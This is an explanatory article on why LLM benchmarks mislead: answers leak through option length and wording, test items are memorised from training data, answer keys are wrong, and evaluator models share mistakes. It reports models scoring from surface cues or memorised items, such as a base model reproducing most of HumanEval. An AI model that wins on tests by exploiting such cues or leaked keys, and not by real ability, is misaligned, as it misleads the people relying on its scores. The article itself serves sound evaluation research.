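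Suppose a question-writing model turns "In what year did the dam reach its present height?" into a multiple-choice item with the options "1962", "1975", "1994" and "1987, when engineers raised it by 8 metres". A model taking the test can pick the last option without reading the passage or the question, because only that option includes extra detail. Benchmark builders can detect this by giving a model only the options and comparing its score with chance, which is 25% for four options.

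Listing only four years would give much less away. But if the dam is famous, a model may answer 1987 from its training data, and the item then tests recall instead of reading. A closed-book test, which presents the question without the passage, detects this. It also catches a question that contains its own answer, such as "In what year did the 1987 works end?" Recalling the year is a problem only in a reading test, because a knowledge test is meant to measure recall.

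If the published question and key were in the training data, the model may repeat the key. That spoils both kinds of test. Builders can search the training text for the item, if that text is public, or check whether the model can reproduce the item.

### Why model-written options leak

Ermilov (2026), in *FormationEval, an open multiple-choice benchmark for petroleum geoscience*, had GPT-5.2 write 505 four-option questions from textbooks and course material, then looked for patterns in the options. The correct answer was the single longest option in over 55% of questions, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Correct answers averaged 86.6 characters and distractors (the wrong options) 69.8. The word "may" appeared 13 times, only in correct answers, and "always" appeared 49 times, only in distractors.

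These patterns arise because the actor adds conditions and hedges to make the key correct, while a sweeping claim is an easy way to make a distractor wrong. The actor also tends to take the key from the passage and invent the distractors afterwards, so the key keeps more of the source's detail and wording. Ermilov's instructions made the problem worse. They told the model to balance the lengths of the options, but the right answer was the longest option in two of the three example questions.

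Ermilov lengthened 136 wrong options, which reduced the share of items whose correct answer was the longest option to 43.2%. Replacing "always" with words like "invariably" helped less, because the replacements also appeared only in wrong options. Ermilov argues that the remaining patterns don't affect comparisons between models because they help all models equally. That holds only if all models exploit the patterns to the same extent.

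In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured how much the options reveal about the correct answer. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct answer from the options alone, then tested it on items it had not seen.

| Benchmark | Origin of the options | Chance | Accuracy from options alone |
|---|---|---|---|
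| MMLU | Human exams | 25% | 39% |
| YourBench's copy of MMLU | A model | 25% | 61% |
| MMLU-Pro | Mostly MMLU, with distractors added by GPT-4 Turbo | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | People with help from models | 10% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA, two-option version | People | 50% | 83% |

The two versions of MMLU give the clearest comparison, and the model-written one leaks far more. MMLU-Pro is harder to interpret because, if the classifier only learned to recognise and discard GPT-4 Turbo's distractors, it would be left with roughly the original MMLU options, on which it already scores 39%.

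These figures show what a model can extract after training on similar items. Models without that training extract less, and Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro without it. But a benchmark can leak answers even when an untrained model scores low. GoldenSwag is a cleaned version of HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a short text. Given only the options, untrained models do worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but the trained classifier did better, scoring 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag.

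### Filtering against one model

A benchmark builder who finds a leak might delete the questions that a model can answer from the options alone. Ovcharov (2026) tried this in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, using 11,990 human-written questions from a Ukrainian examination for judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 saw each question's options eight times in random orders, without the question itself, and chose the correct answer 38.3% of the time. Ovcharov removed the questions it got right at least five times, along with a few that had too few readable replies. On the remaining 8,128, Haiku scored 20.4%.

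GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, scored 51.5% on the same items without seeing the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 32.0%, and most of the weaker models were close to chance. So the filter did not stop a stronger model from exploiting the leak, which helped some models more than others.

When models see only the answer options, their scores need to be corrected for a preference for certain letters. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2%, apparently above chance, but it answered A on 92% of items, and A was the correct answer on 29% of items. Ovcharov calculated the score each model would get from its letter preferences alone and subtracted it. That left Llama with an advantage of half a percentage point and GPT-5.6 with one of 26.5 points.

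Ovcharov also tried replacing the distractors with correct answers to other questions. Sonnet's score from the options alone fell from 38.6% to 16.8%, well below the 25% expected by chance. Ovcharov considers the new set just as exploitable, because a test-taker could avoid the option Sonnet prefers. That seems too harsh, since ruling out Sonnet's choice and guessing among the other three options would score only about 28%.

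In a smaller trial, Sonnet wrote new distractors for 113 items. It then scored 38.1% from the options alone, against 27.4% with the original human-written distractors. Sonnet may have recognised its own writing, but the sample is too small to establish a difference between the scores.

### When success without the question is legitimate

One of the Ukrainian items is about what a child under 14 may do independently. Two of the options are "perform minor everyday transactions" and "perform various everyday transactions". Only the first is the legal phrase, so a model that picks it without seeing the question is using some legal knowledge.

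Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) studied this in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* by reading models' written reasoning. GPT-5 answered 55.7% of a sample from ARC, a school science test, from the options alone. Models sometimes relied on crude cues, for example picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number, but they also recalled facts, ruled out false statements and tried to work out the missing question. When models tried to infer an ARC question, their guess matched the original 83% of the time if they answered correctly and 9% of the time if they answered incorrectly. A high score from the options alone does not by itself prove that the items are bad, although written reasoning may not show how a model reached its answer, and some of the guesses about the question may have come from memory.

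Benchmark builders can also use a model's reasoning to see what to repair in a question. One item asked what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the choices were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Shown only the choices, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine because everything else belonged in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model no longer picked the correct answer from the choices alone.

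Changing the format is more thorough. LEXam is a set of Swiss law exam questions. In the part Ovcharov tested, the options are references to statements in the question, such as "i and iii". GPT-5.6 and Sonnet both scored 22.8% without the questions. Chandak and colleagues remove the options, let the tested model answer in its own words, and have another model compare its answer with the key. This works only for questions specific enough to have one right answer.

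### The surface-feature audit

A classifier that sees only the style of the answers can't use knowledge to pick the right one, as a language model shown only the options might. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) built such a classifier in *Judging by the Cover* from six features: whether an answer starts with a negation, how many negations it contains, how often it hedges, its word count, its average word length, and how varied its words are. They trained it on part of each dataset and tested it on the rest, keeping both answers of a pair in the same part.

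They measured leakage by AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

HaluEval QA, which pairs correct answers with model-written false ones, had the highest AUC of the 14 existing benchmarks, at 0.973. The false answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3, so the shorter answer is nearly always the correct one. Without the features for length and word variety, the AUC drops to 0.544. HaluBench, a later benchmark, has the same problem because 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples come from HaluEval QA.

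The classifier scored 0.821 on MedHallu, which pairs conclusions from medical papers with false answers written by a model. Word count alone scores 0.710, so length explains only part of this. In both datasets, people wrote the true answers and a model wrote the false ones, so the classifier may be detecting who wrote an answer as much as whether it is false. Having one model write both answers should reduce this problem but may not remove it. For the study, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both answers to 131 new questions, with instructions to ignore style. The six-feature classifier, trained on the two-option TruthfulQA, still chose correctly on 59.5% of them, just enough to distinguish the result from chance.

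Human-written sets leak answers too. TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, had an AUC of 0.715, and MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, had 0.641. PIQA, a test of practical common sense, had only 0.509, and RTE, another test of inference between sentences, had 0.500. A low AUC rules out only the leaks that these six features can detect. On TruthfulQA, the features give 68.9% accuracy, while Chandak's trained language model reached 83% by using subtler cues, knowledge of the world, or both.

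Namjoo and colleagues then cleaned TruthfulQA. Their program repeatedly removes the pair that contributes most to the pattern and retrains the classifier, stopping once the AUC is 0.53 or lower. It then restores any pairs that do not push the AUC above 0.53. This left 476 of the 790 pairs, with an AUC of 0.528.

The researchers report how cleaning affected model rankings rather than average scores. Across 14 open models, the rank correlation between the cleaned and full sets was 0.915, where 1 means the same order. Random subsets of the same size had an average correlation of 0.961 with the full set, and 8% of them had a lower correlation than the cleaned set. Cleaning therefore changed the order only slightly more than discarding pairs at random.

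Cleaning had a larger effect when TruthfulQA was used as training data. The researchers trained truth classifiers on the internal representations of nine small models, then tested them on new pairs in which the false answers had the style of TruthfulQA's true ones. The classifier based on Llama-3.2-3B got 26.7% right after training on the full set and 45.0% after training on the cleaned set. Eight of the nine classifiers improved, five of them by a statistically significant margin. Cleaning made no significant difference to any of the nine on naturally written pairs.

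Cleaning skewed the mix of subjects in TruthfulQA. The benchmark asks about misconceptions, so the right answer is often just "No" or "Nothing happens." The program kept 1 of 10 pairs on politics and 6 of 22 on superstitions, but 14 of 16 on misquotations.

### Closed-book tests and the usual remedy

*Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines leakage error for reading tests as a model's accuracy without the passage. It also measures how much accuracy rises when the model receives the right passage. On three well-known question sets, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered between 31% and 82% of items correctly without the passage.

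Asking a model to write questions that require the passage helps only partly. GPT-4o mini wrote new passages, questions and answers under this instruction, and the three tested models still answered 18% to 53% of the questions without the passage. Liu and colleagues achieved lower leakage error, between 1.4% and 17%, by replacing the names in existing items with unfamiliar ones and rejecting any item that a model answered without the passage in three attempts.

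Models sometimes answer closed-book questions correctly by guessing. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) told six models to guess when unsure, and estimated that they would get about 3% of its document questions right by chance, because some were yes/no questions or offered two choices. *RECON* (2026) instead told three models to abstain unless confident. Its filter removed 190 of 1,604 questions because models could answer them from prior knowledge.

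The usual remedy is to drop questions that models can answer without the source. *HEUREKABENCH* (Panigrahi, Videnović and Brbić, 2026) applies this to questions that an AI agent should answer by analysing data from published cell biology studies. GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet first tried every question without the data. The researchers dropped each multiple-choice question that both models answered correctly, and each open-ended question on which both scored above 3 out of 5. They then reviewed the rest by hand for invented content, duplicates and claims they had not reproduced, and ended up with 50 questions of each type.

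Discarding a question only when both models answer it correctly without the data prevents one lucky guess from removing it, but also keeps questions that only one model can answer from prior knowledge. GPT-5 still answered 34.7% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the data, compared with 53.4% on BaisBench, a similar test that a single model wrote without validation. The whole difference can't be attributed to the filter, because Panigrahi and colleagues also wrote their questions differently and checked the underlying findings by running code.

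The filter raises the share of defective items in two ways. It removes sound items that are easy for the filtering models, even if weaker models would need the source to answer them. It also keeps items that models get wrong only because the answer key is wrong. If the key mistakenly dates a famous dam to 1962 and both models correctly answer 1987, the filter marks both wrong and keeps the item.

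In Liu and colleagues' results, GPT-5 scored about 84% when given the right passage for original items from HotpotQA, a set whose questions combine facts from several documents, but 43% on the rewritten and filtered items. Memorization may have raised the first score, and the new items may be harder to read, but some of them may also be broken. A low closed-book score, measured without the passage, is a good sign only if models can answer the items when given the passage.

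### Test items in the training data

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looks for test items in four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted another test item as leaked only if the model reproduced the item's full question, any options or context, and the answer exactly, apart from capitalization and spacing.

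Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions. In one problem it copied the misspelling "examble". DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA. When the researchers counted every leaked item as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models, while DeepSeek's fell from 78.0 to 76.5. This adjustment is severe, because ERNIE could probably have solved some of the leaked items anyway. However, the strict matching also misses items that a model has memorized only loosely.

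Another check works on models that can only be queried. Ovcharov hid one distractor from each of 406 items and asked models to reproduce it. Nobody can deduce an examiner's invented wrong answer from the law, so a close match suggests that the model has seen the item. Gemini 3.1 Pro closely matched the hidden distractor on 8.6% of items and GPT-5.4 on 6.4%. When given only the options, neither model did better on the items it seemed to remember, so memory probably doesn't explain their success at answering from the options alone.

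No existing model has trained on a newly written item, although its passage may be old. However, an item that appears new may have been memorized. ERNIE wrote out old test items after seeing a few examples, and builders often give an actor examples when asking for new items. An actor with a similar memory could return a published item as if it were new, and a search for duplicates within the new set would not find it.

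## Wrong answer keys and what they do to scores

An item that doesn't give away its answer can still have a faulty key, one that is not the single right answer to the question. Researchers call this label noise. The key may be wrong, the question may have two or more defensible answers, or none of the options may be correct.

A wrong key can come from a simple slip. One problem in SVAMP, a human-written set of school arithmetic problems, describes 14 bags containing 28 cookies in all and asks how many bags there are. The key is 2, the number of cookies in each bag. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) found this item while cleaning 15 older benchmarks for *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*

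BenchMaker, the generator that Yuan and colleagues built, produced an item with too many right answers. In the story, Mark receives an award at a family reunion and forgets to thank his sister Lily, who organised the event that earned it for him. The test-taker must choose Lily's most likely response. In all four options she congratulates him and adds that she feels overlooked. The key is C, but nothing in the story makes C more likely than the other three.

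The dam question ("In what year did the dam reach its present height?") would have no correct option if the choices were 1962, 1975, 1994 and 2001. Sometimes the question itself cannot be answered. Vendrow and colleagues found a mathematics item in MMLU that asks about a curve "given parametrically by the equations" but omits the equations.

Reviewers can disagree about which fault an item has. One question in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard questions in many fields, is about a technique in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each piece. It asks what acceptance rate to expect when the same model does both jobs. The original key was "less than 1", because the two computations round numbers slightly differently. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changed the key to exactly 1, the theoretical value, though an engineer could reasonably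 defend the original.

### What people find when they check model-written items

Yuan and colleagues checked 80 randomly chosen BenchMaker items by hand. Three had wrong keys and three had no correct option, a defect rate of 7.5%. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 16%. A model judge flagged five items, but only three were among the six the researchers found. Its total was close to theirs because its two false alarms partly offset its three misses.

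The true rate may be higher than 7.5%, because the researchers report no items with several defensible answers, and two of the five sample items in their paper seem to have this fault. One is the item about Lily. In the other, a woman with diabetes changes her diet, starts walking every day, and begins taking a new medicine and a herbal supplement. The task is to choose which of ten causes best explains her fatigue, headaches and weight gain. The keyed answer is the medicine, but the question gives no reason to rule out the supplement. These samples were not chosen at random, so they can't be used to estimate how common the fault is.

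*AutoCodeBench*, a set of 3,920 programming problems from the Chinese company Tencent, has a stronger safeguard than BenchMaker. The answer key for each problem is a set of tests that the tested model's program must pass. The pipeline has a model write a working program, then runs it to get the correct output for each test, so the tests always match a program that works. Only after that does the model write the problem description.

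Six professional annotators checked AutoCodeBench problems in six of the benchmark's 20 programming languages. They accepted 87.6%, so about one in eight was faulty. The acceptance rate ranged from 83.5% for Python to 93.3% for Shell. *AutoCodeBench* does not give the number of problems checked, so readers cannot calculate a confidence interval.

The most common fault was an incomplete description. Some tests call a function by a name that the description never mentions, and others require a specific message that it doesn't give, so a model can write a good program and still fail. Running the reference program cannot reveal this fault because that program already has the right names and messages.

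The annotators' instructions probably made them lenient. They were to assume that the problem description was correct and to accept tests that missed some boundary cases. They also saw a critique of each problem by DeepSeek-R1, which the pipeline had already used as its critic to filter the problems. If DeepSeek-R1 had overlooked a fault then, its critique could well have led the annotators to overlook it too.

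Other builders of programming benchmarks have the same difficulty. In *BenchMeUp*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2026) had AI agents build software engineering tests from written specifications. Each test took 36 minutes and cost $0.79 on average. Their system runs every finished test in a fresh environment, but they caution that a test's validity still needs checking beyond whether it runs.

### Human-written benchmarks have errors too

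Vendrow and colleagues gave samples from their 15 benchmarks to several leading models and inspected every question where at least one model's answer differed from the key. They removed badly written questions and corrected wrong keys. Their counts of faulty questions are a minimum, because they did not inspect questions where every model agreed with the key.

GSM8K, a well-known set of school arithmetic problems, had 26 bad questions and one wrong key among the 300 items checked. That is 9%, although the paper's introduction gives 5%. Only two of 270 high-school mathematics questions from MMLU were bad. The three reading tests were far worse, largely because their questions were so open-ended that nobody could list every acceptable answer. In SQuAD 2.0, one of the three, crowdworkers had also altered questions to make them unanswerable, producing oddities such as "What isn't the gender income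 inequality in Bahrain?"

Ordinary exams also have errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of how well models reason about statistics, reviewed multiple-choice items that at most one model had answered correctly. It found two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice items of a high-school exam and none among the 48 in two other exams combined.

HLE still contained many faulty items after its organisers tried to clean it. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the organisers offered rewards for finding errors and removed every item correctly flagged before finalising the set at 2,500 questions in April 2025. Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba then had specialists review all 2,500, who passed 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689.

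The 73% figure overstates how much of HLE is defective, because many of the revisions corrected only the worked solution, which does not affect scores, and an unsettled item may be sound. The published scores suggest a better estimate, that the question or key changed in about 26% of text-only items. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 38.0 percentage points on those items and by 9.95 points on the full text-only set, which implies 26% if its results on the other items stayed the same. The same calculation gives 26% for four of the other six models in the results, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two.

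Some of those revisions may also be wrong. The specialists made the final decisions, but they could see models' answers and proposed repairs. After the repairs, GPT-5.2 scored 52% on the changed items and 43% on the full set. The changed items may be easier, or the specialists may have leaned towards answers that models tend to give.

The table compares these results. The reading tests are HotpotQA, SQuAD 2.0 and DROP taken together.

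| Benchmark | Written by | Items | Share defective | Items that people inspected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BenchMaker | A model | 80 | 7.5% | All |
| AutoCodeBench, six languages | Models | Not given | 12.4% | All |
| MMLU, high-school mathematics | People | 270 | 0.7% | Those that some model got wrong |
| GSM8K | People | 300 | 9% | Those that some model got wrong |
| SVAMP | People | 300 | 10% | Those that some model got wrong |
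| Three reading tests | People | 750 | 28% | Those that some model got wrong |
| High-school statistics exam | People | 25 | 8% | Those that at most one model got right |
| HLE, text only | People | Part of 2,500 | About 26% | All |

The model-written sets fall within the range of the human-written ones. This does not show that models write keys as well as people do, because the subjects and standards of review differ, and no team here checked the two kinds of item side by side. Yuan and colleagues did compare BenchMaker with three human-written benchmarks, but they used a model judge. After they adjusted the judge's scores so that each human-written set received 1, BenchMaker's items scored 1.02 against MMLU-Pro, 1.03 against HellaSwag and 0.93 against MATH, a set of competition problems. The judge missed half of the defective items in the hand-checked sample, so its scores are weak evidence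 for differences this small.

Errors in human-written benchmarks also carry over into automated ones. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), which uses a statistical model of test results to find suspicious questions, traced faults in newer benchmarks to GSM8K and MMLU-Pro. The builders of the newer benchmarks had assumed the old answer keys were correct, and sometimes a single error reappeared in many generated variants of the same question.

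### How label noise changes a score

Suppose a benchmark has a share K of items with label noise. A model answers a share a of the sound items correctly, and on the noisy items its answer matches the key at a rate p. The sound items contribute (1 − K)a to its score and the noisy items contribute Kp, so:

observed accuracy = (1 − K)a + Kp

If 100 of a test's 1,000 items have wrong keys, K = 0.10. A model that gets 80% of the other 900 items right earns 720 points from them. If it also matches 10% of the wrong keys, it earns another 10 points, and its observed accuracy is 73%.

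A perfect model always gives the true answer (a = 1), so it never matches a wrong key (p = 0) and scores 1 − K, or 90% in this example. A model can score higher only by giving some of the same wrong answers as the key.

With BenchMaker's measured defect rate, the ceiling would be 92.5%, or between 84% and 97% given the uncertainty in the audit. The actual ceiling would be slightly higher, because a model that has to choose from a list with no correct option will sometimes pick the keyed answer by luck. For the six audited languages in *AutoCodeBench*, the ceiling is about 87.6%. Claude Opus 4 solved 44.6% of those problems. If it failed every faulty problem, it solved about 51% of the rest.

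Label noise is most harmful near the top of the scale. With K = 0.10 and p = 0, a model that is right on 98% of sound items has an observed error rate of 11.8%, and one that is right on 99% has a rate of 10.9%. The second model makes half as many real mistakes but scores only slightly better. The models that Vendrow and colleagues tested averaged 18.8 errors on SVAMP before the benchmark was cleaned and 4.3 afterwards, so 77% of their apparent errors came from the benchmark. On GSM8K, the share was 48%.

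The value of p depends on the kind of fault. If a four-option item has a wrong key, a model that knows the answer loses the point, while a model that guesses at random has a 25% chance of getting it. If two options are equally defensible, a good model will match the key about half the time. If the question is badly worded but the key is the answer the writer intended, p can be much higher.

The GSM8K sample had 27 defective items, but cleaning it reduced the average model's errors only from 10.1 to 5.2. The average model therefore missed about 5 of the defective items and matched the published answers to roughly four-fifths of them. One of these problems starts with ten cattle stalls and later refers to "the twenty stalls". A model can still match the published answer by doing the calculation that the writer probably had in mind, or it may have memorized the answer.

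Two benchmarks with similar defect rates can distort scores by very different amounts. All six defects in the BenchMaker sample were wrong keys or missing answers, and a good model usually loses the point on such questions. Most of the defects in GSM8K were wording faults, and models could often answer correctly despite them.

### Does noise change the ranking?

Builders often care less about exact scores than about which model is better. Yuan and colleagues argue that label noise does not affect the statistical significance of a ranking, as long as it has no bias. Their argument assumes that models A and B have the same p. The Kp term then cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, leaving:

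true difference = observed difference / (1 − K)

To judge whether the difference could be due to chance, they divide it by its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. The result is a z-score. Correcting for noise divides both the difference and its standard error by 1 − K, so K cancels again. With N items and observed accuracies s_A and s_B:

z = (s_A − s_B)√N / √(s_A(1 − s_A) + s_B(1 − s_B))

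The algebra correctly shows that a researcher with the two observed scores can calculate z without knowing K. But a clean test might have produced a different z, because the noise has already changed those scores.

For example, suppose model A is right on 80% of sound items and model B on 76%, and the test has 1,000 items. On a clean test, z is about 2.16. If K = 0.10 and p = 0.10 for both models, the observed scores become 73% and 69.4%, the difference shrinks from 4 points to 3.6, and z falls to about 1.78. The usual threshold for significance is 1.96, so the difference is significant on the clean test but not on the noisy one.

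Scores vary by chance from test to test. Over many tests like this one, the clean version would detect A's lead about 58% of the time and the noisy version about 43%. Noise makes a test less powerful even when it favors neither model. The builder would need about 1,480 noisy items to get back to a z of 2.16. Finding and deleting the 100 bad items would leave 900 and raise z to about 2.05.

The paper also converts z into a probability incorrectly. It gives the probability that A is really better as 1 − Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z. For z = 1.78 this is about 4%, which would mean that the model with the higher score is almost certainly worse. A bigger lead would make the probability even smaller. The appendix repeats the formula and also calls the result the p-value. That name is correct, because the result is the chance that two equally good models would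 produce a lead at least this large for A. The probability that A is better is closer to Φ(z), or 96%, if there was no reason to favour either model beforehand.

### When models match faulty keys at different rates

Assuming equal p is reasonable when wrong keys are random errors. Suppose a four-option item has a wrong key, and a model that misses the true answer picks one of the other three options at random. It will match the key a third of the time. Model A, which picks the true answer 80% of the time, will have a p of 6.7%, and model B, which picks it 76% of the time, will have a p of 8%. With K = 0.10, this difference in p reduces A's lead by only about 0.13 points.

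On real benchmarks, the rates can be much further from equal. Zhai and colleagues revised the question or key of some HLE items and report how often models matched the original keys on those items. The rates ranged from 7.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 20.0% for Claude Opus 4.6, and models with higher overall scores generally had higher rates. Some of these items had a correct key but a badly worded question, so stronger models may have matched more keys because they were better at working out what the writer meant.

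The faulty items exaggerated some differences between models. Gemini 3 Pro led DeepSeek-V3.2 by 15.5 points on the original text-only set and by 11.8 on the revised one. On the changed items alone, its lead fell from 11.1 points to 1.5. But the seven models stayed in the same order, except that the revised set broke a tie between Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Rankings can evidently stay mostly the same despite a good deal of noise when the models are far apart and the noise favours those already ahead.

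They are less secure when the noise favours the weaker model. In the example with 1,000 items and K = 0.10, B would tie with A if it matched the wrong keys 36 percentage points more often. That might happen if B tends to repeat the mistakes of the model that wrote the keys. With K = 0.26, as in HLE, a difference of about 11 points would cancel a true four-point lead. Adding more items would not reduce this bias and would make the wrong ranking look more certain.

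The formula for z has another limitation, unrelated to wrong keys, which is that it treats the two models as if they had answered separate samples of questions when they answered the same ones. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, recommends comparing models question by question, which removes much of the variation caused by differences in question difficulty. In the noisy example, if exactly one of the two models is right on 20% of the questions, the paired calculation gives a z of about 2.55 instead of 1.78.

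Wang also found that much of the remaining uncertainty comes from models giving different answers when asked the same question again. Averaging several answers to each question therefore makes a comparison more sensitive, but it does not remove the error from a wrong key, because that error repeats every time.

Faulty items can make the top places on a public leaderboard almost meaningless, because the leading systems often have similar scores. *SALUS* (2026) estimates that 37% of the items are faulty in the development set of BIRD, a test of turning plain-language questions into database queries. At that rate, the ranking cannot reliably separate the top system from the next 20. The estimate relies on several AI agents, so it is less certain than a full human review would be.

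BIRD's official ranking uses a hidden test set. About five in six pairs of the top 30 systems on that set rank in the same order on the development set. This is reassuring if the hidden set is much cleaner than the development set, but if the two have similar faults, a system that is good at matching faulty keys will do well on both.

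## What the evaluator and the critic miss

The number of faulty items in a finished benchmark depends on how many the actor writes and how many get past the evaluator and the critic. A filter's catch rate is the share of faulty items it rejects, and its false rejection rate is the share of sound items it rejects. Both rates are needed to judge a filter, since a filter that rejected everything would have a catch rate of 100%.

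### Two filters in a row

Suppose the actor writes 1,000 drafts and 200 of them are defective. An evaluator with a catch rate of 70% and a false rejection rate of 10% rejects 140 defective drafts and 80 sound ones. That leaves 60 defective and 720 sound items, a defect rate of 7.7%.

If a critic has the same two rates and its errors are independent of the evaluator's, it catches 70% of the 60 remaining defective items and wrongly rejects 10% of the 720 sound ones. The defect rate falls to 2.7%.

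But suppose the critic misses exactly the defective items that the evaluator missed. It would still catch 70% of the defective items in the original drafts, but the evaluator has already removed those. The remaining 60 defective items all pass. The critic still rejects 72 sound items, so the defect rate rises slightly, to 8.5%.

| Stage | Defective | Sound | Defect rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts | 200 | 800 | 20% |
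| After the evaluator | 60 | 720 | 7.7% |
| After a critic that catches 70% of the rest | 18 | 648 | 2.7% |
| After a critic that catches 35% of the rest | 39 | 648 | 5.7% |
| After a critic that catches none of the rest | 60 | 648 | 8.5% |

The general rule is simplest with odds, the number of defective items divided by the number of sound ones:

odds after = odds before × (1 − catch rate) / (1 − false rejection rate)

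The drafts contain 200 defective items and 800 sound ones, a ratio of 0.25. The evaluator passes 30% of the defective items and 90% of the sound ones, which cuts the ratio to a third. A filter lowers the defect rate only if it rejects a larger share of the defective items that reach it than of the sound ones. The critic rejects 10% of sound items, so it has to catch more than 6 of the 60 remaining defective items to lower the defect rate further.

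Improving the actor can lower the defect rate almost as much as adding a second filter. If only 100 of the 1,000 drafts were defective, the evaluator alone would lower the defect rate to 3.6%, and the builder would keep 810 sound items instead of 648.

### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses published answers from two leaderboards to measure how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On Stanford's HELM, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong options would match a third of the time, but the average pair matched 60% of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most of them with ten options. The average pair matched 42% of the time, compared with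 13% by chance.

Part of this agreement has innocent explanations. Exam writers try to make wrong options tempting, and those options attract people as well as models. Wrong answer keys also inflate the figure, because when the key is wrong, two models that both give the correct answer are counted as making the same mistake.

Models from the same company matched more often, by about 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face. Accuracy mattered more on HELM. The regression predicts a match rate of 60% for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74% if both are one standard deviation above average. Wrong answer keys may explain some of this too, since accurate models give the true answer more often.

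Using models from two companies doesn't guarantee different mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, both got about 22% of the HELM questions wrong, and on those questions they gave the same answer 99.87% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A builder who used one as actor and the other as evaluator would have had almost no protection against the actor's mistakes.

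Suppose an evaluator answers each question itself and rejects the item if its answer differs from the key. It passes a wrong key only when it makes the same mistake as the actor. If it gets half of the questions with wrong keys wrong, and its wrong answers match the actor's a third of the time, it misses 17% of the wrong keys. If they match 60% of the time, it misses 30% and catches 70%, as in the example above.

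The "half" in this calculation is an assumption. The match rate describes what happens when both models are wrong, and leaves open how often they are wrong on the same questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combine the two in a single measure of similarity, CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement):

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

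Chance agreement is how often two independent models would agree if they had the same accuracies as the models being compared. For example, two independent models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly would both be right on 64% of them and pick the same wrong option on 1.3%, so chance agreement is 65.3%. If two real models with that accuracy agree on 75%, their CAPA is 0.28. A CAPA of 0 means that two models agree no more than independent models would. The full version of CAPA uses the probability that each model gives to every option, not just its top choice.

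Goel and colleagues calculated CAPA for 130 models on two collections of hard questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy, and the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, the kind builders use. Both studies appeared in the first half of 2025, so they don't cover the models in use now. If the trend has continued, today's best models share even more of their mistakes than the models studied.

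In another experiment, nine models judged free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key, much as an evaluator without a source passage has to judge the actor's key. All nine gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for how accurate those models were.

One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family that got only 41% right on the multiple-choice version of the same questions. If the smaller model did no better without options, at least 59% of its answers were wrong. The judge rejected only 29% of all the answers, so it caught at most 49% of the wrong ones. The same calculation for Llama-3.1-70B, from a different family, gives a maximum of 67%.

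### What a majority vote can fix

A builder might replace the single evaluator with a panel of models and reject an item when most of them object. How much this helps depends on how much the models' errors overlap. Suppose each model misses 30% of defective items and rejects 10% of sound ones, as before, and that false rejections are independent. In the first case, misses are also independent. In the second, every model misses the same 20% of defective items, and each independently misses one in eight of the rest, so its overall miss rate is still 30%.

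| Panel size | Defective items missed, independent errors | Resulting defect rate | Defective items missed, some errors shared | Resulting defect rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 7.7% | 30% | 7.7% |
| 3 | 22% | 5.3% | 23% | 5.7% |
| 11 | 8% | 1.9% | 20% | 4.8% |

With three models, a panel whose errors are independent and one whose models share some errors miss similar proportions of defective items. With eleven, the independent panel misses only 8%, while the other still misses at least the 20% that every model misses. Adding models reduces the errors that differ between them but not the ones they all share.

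The panel of three leaves more defects than the evaluator and independent critic did (5.3% versus 2.7%), because an item now needs only two of three votes, whereas before it had to pass both filters. But the panel also keeps more sound items (778 versus 648).

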